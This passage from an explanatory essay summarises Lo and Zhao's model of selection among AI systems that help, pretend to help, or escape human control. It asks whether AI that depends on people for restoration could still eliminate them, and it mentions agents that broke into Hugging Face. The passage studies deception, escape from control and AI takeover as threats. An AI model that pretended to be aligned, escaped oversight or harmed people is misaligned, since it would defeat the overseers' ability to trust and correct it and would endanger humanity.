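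Harsher punishment does not reliably favour helpful systems. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people restrict the copying of systems they judge self-directed, but misjudge 10 per cent of systems. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Systems that really help do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. A lighter penalty leaves self-directed systems ahead. A heavier one favours pretence, because people still penalise some honest systems by mistake but do not penalise successful pretenders. Similarly, breeders who select strictly using imperfect tests can produce animals that are good at passing tests.

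The figures for restoration also assume that instances of the same lineage act independently, so that some can help while others do not. If they all acted together, the lineage would be either entirely aligned or entirely self-directed. In the example with perfect accuracy, aligned behaviour would then disappear once *R* exceeded about 0.006, instead of 0.20. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fell between these extremes, since more than half joined in but many did not.

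### Whether dependent AI could eliminate people

Some helpful behaviour by AI may not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow without AI, that aligned instances increase its growth and that self-directed ones reduce it. They also assume that AI's effect increases as instances become more numerous relative to people. If the two kinds of instance have equal and opposite effects, and AI's influence can grow without limit, at least half of all instances must be aligned to prevent the human population from eventually shrinking. In the example, selection favours an aligned share of at most a fifth.

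If AI can restore itself and would grow faster than people even without their help, the human population can decline towards zero. Fewer people can restore fewer AI systems, which weakens AI's incentive to help people and speeds up the decline. Luck can also decide the outcome. Humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that started from identical conditions. Early failures helped people because they slowed the growth of AI while the human population was still increasing. The starting conditions were invented, so the 52 per cent is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

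In the model, if AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer AI systems, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. AI then does less harm, and the human population recovers. This result also assumes that shared failures keep happening, that people's ability to restore AI falls to zero as their population does, and that AI's effect on human population growth is limited.

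The protection is weaker than "cannot drive humans to zero" may suggest. The model treats population as a continuous quantity, so the modeled population can fall extremely low and still recover, whereas a real one can die out. The model also assumes that harm gradually affects population growth, which leaves out a sudden attack. And a dependent AI population needs people only after a shared failure. If failures come once every 50 cycles on average, and each cycle takes between three months and a year, the average wait is between about 12 and 50 years, during which the AIs could do a great deal of harm.

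In one respect, though, the model understates how much AI depends on people today, because it lets AI keep growing between failures however few people are left. Real data centres constantly need people to supply power and replace parts, so AI that destroyed its human workforce would soon have difficulty running. But this protection has the same time limit as Butler's, and dependence doesn't guarantee people's safety, since parasites can kill the hosts they depend on.

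Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, including how often whole lineages fail. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from wide ranges of plausible values, assuming that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough aligned behaviour for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations, but this rose to 36.4 per cent when people also rewarded aligned instances with extra resources equal to 20 per cent of the normal amount. These percentages depend on the ranges they chose and are not probabilities of survival. The size of the increase suggests that people would be safer continually rewarding AI systems for good behaviour than relying on the systems' need for repair.
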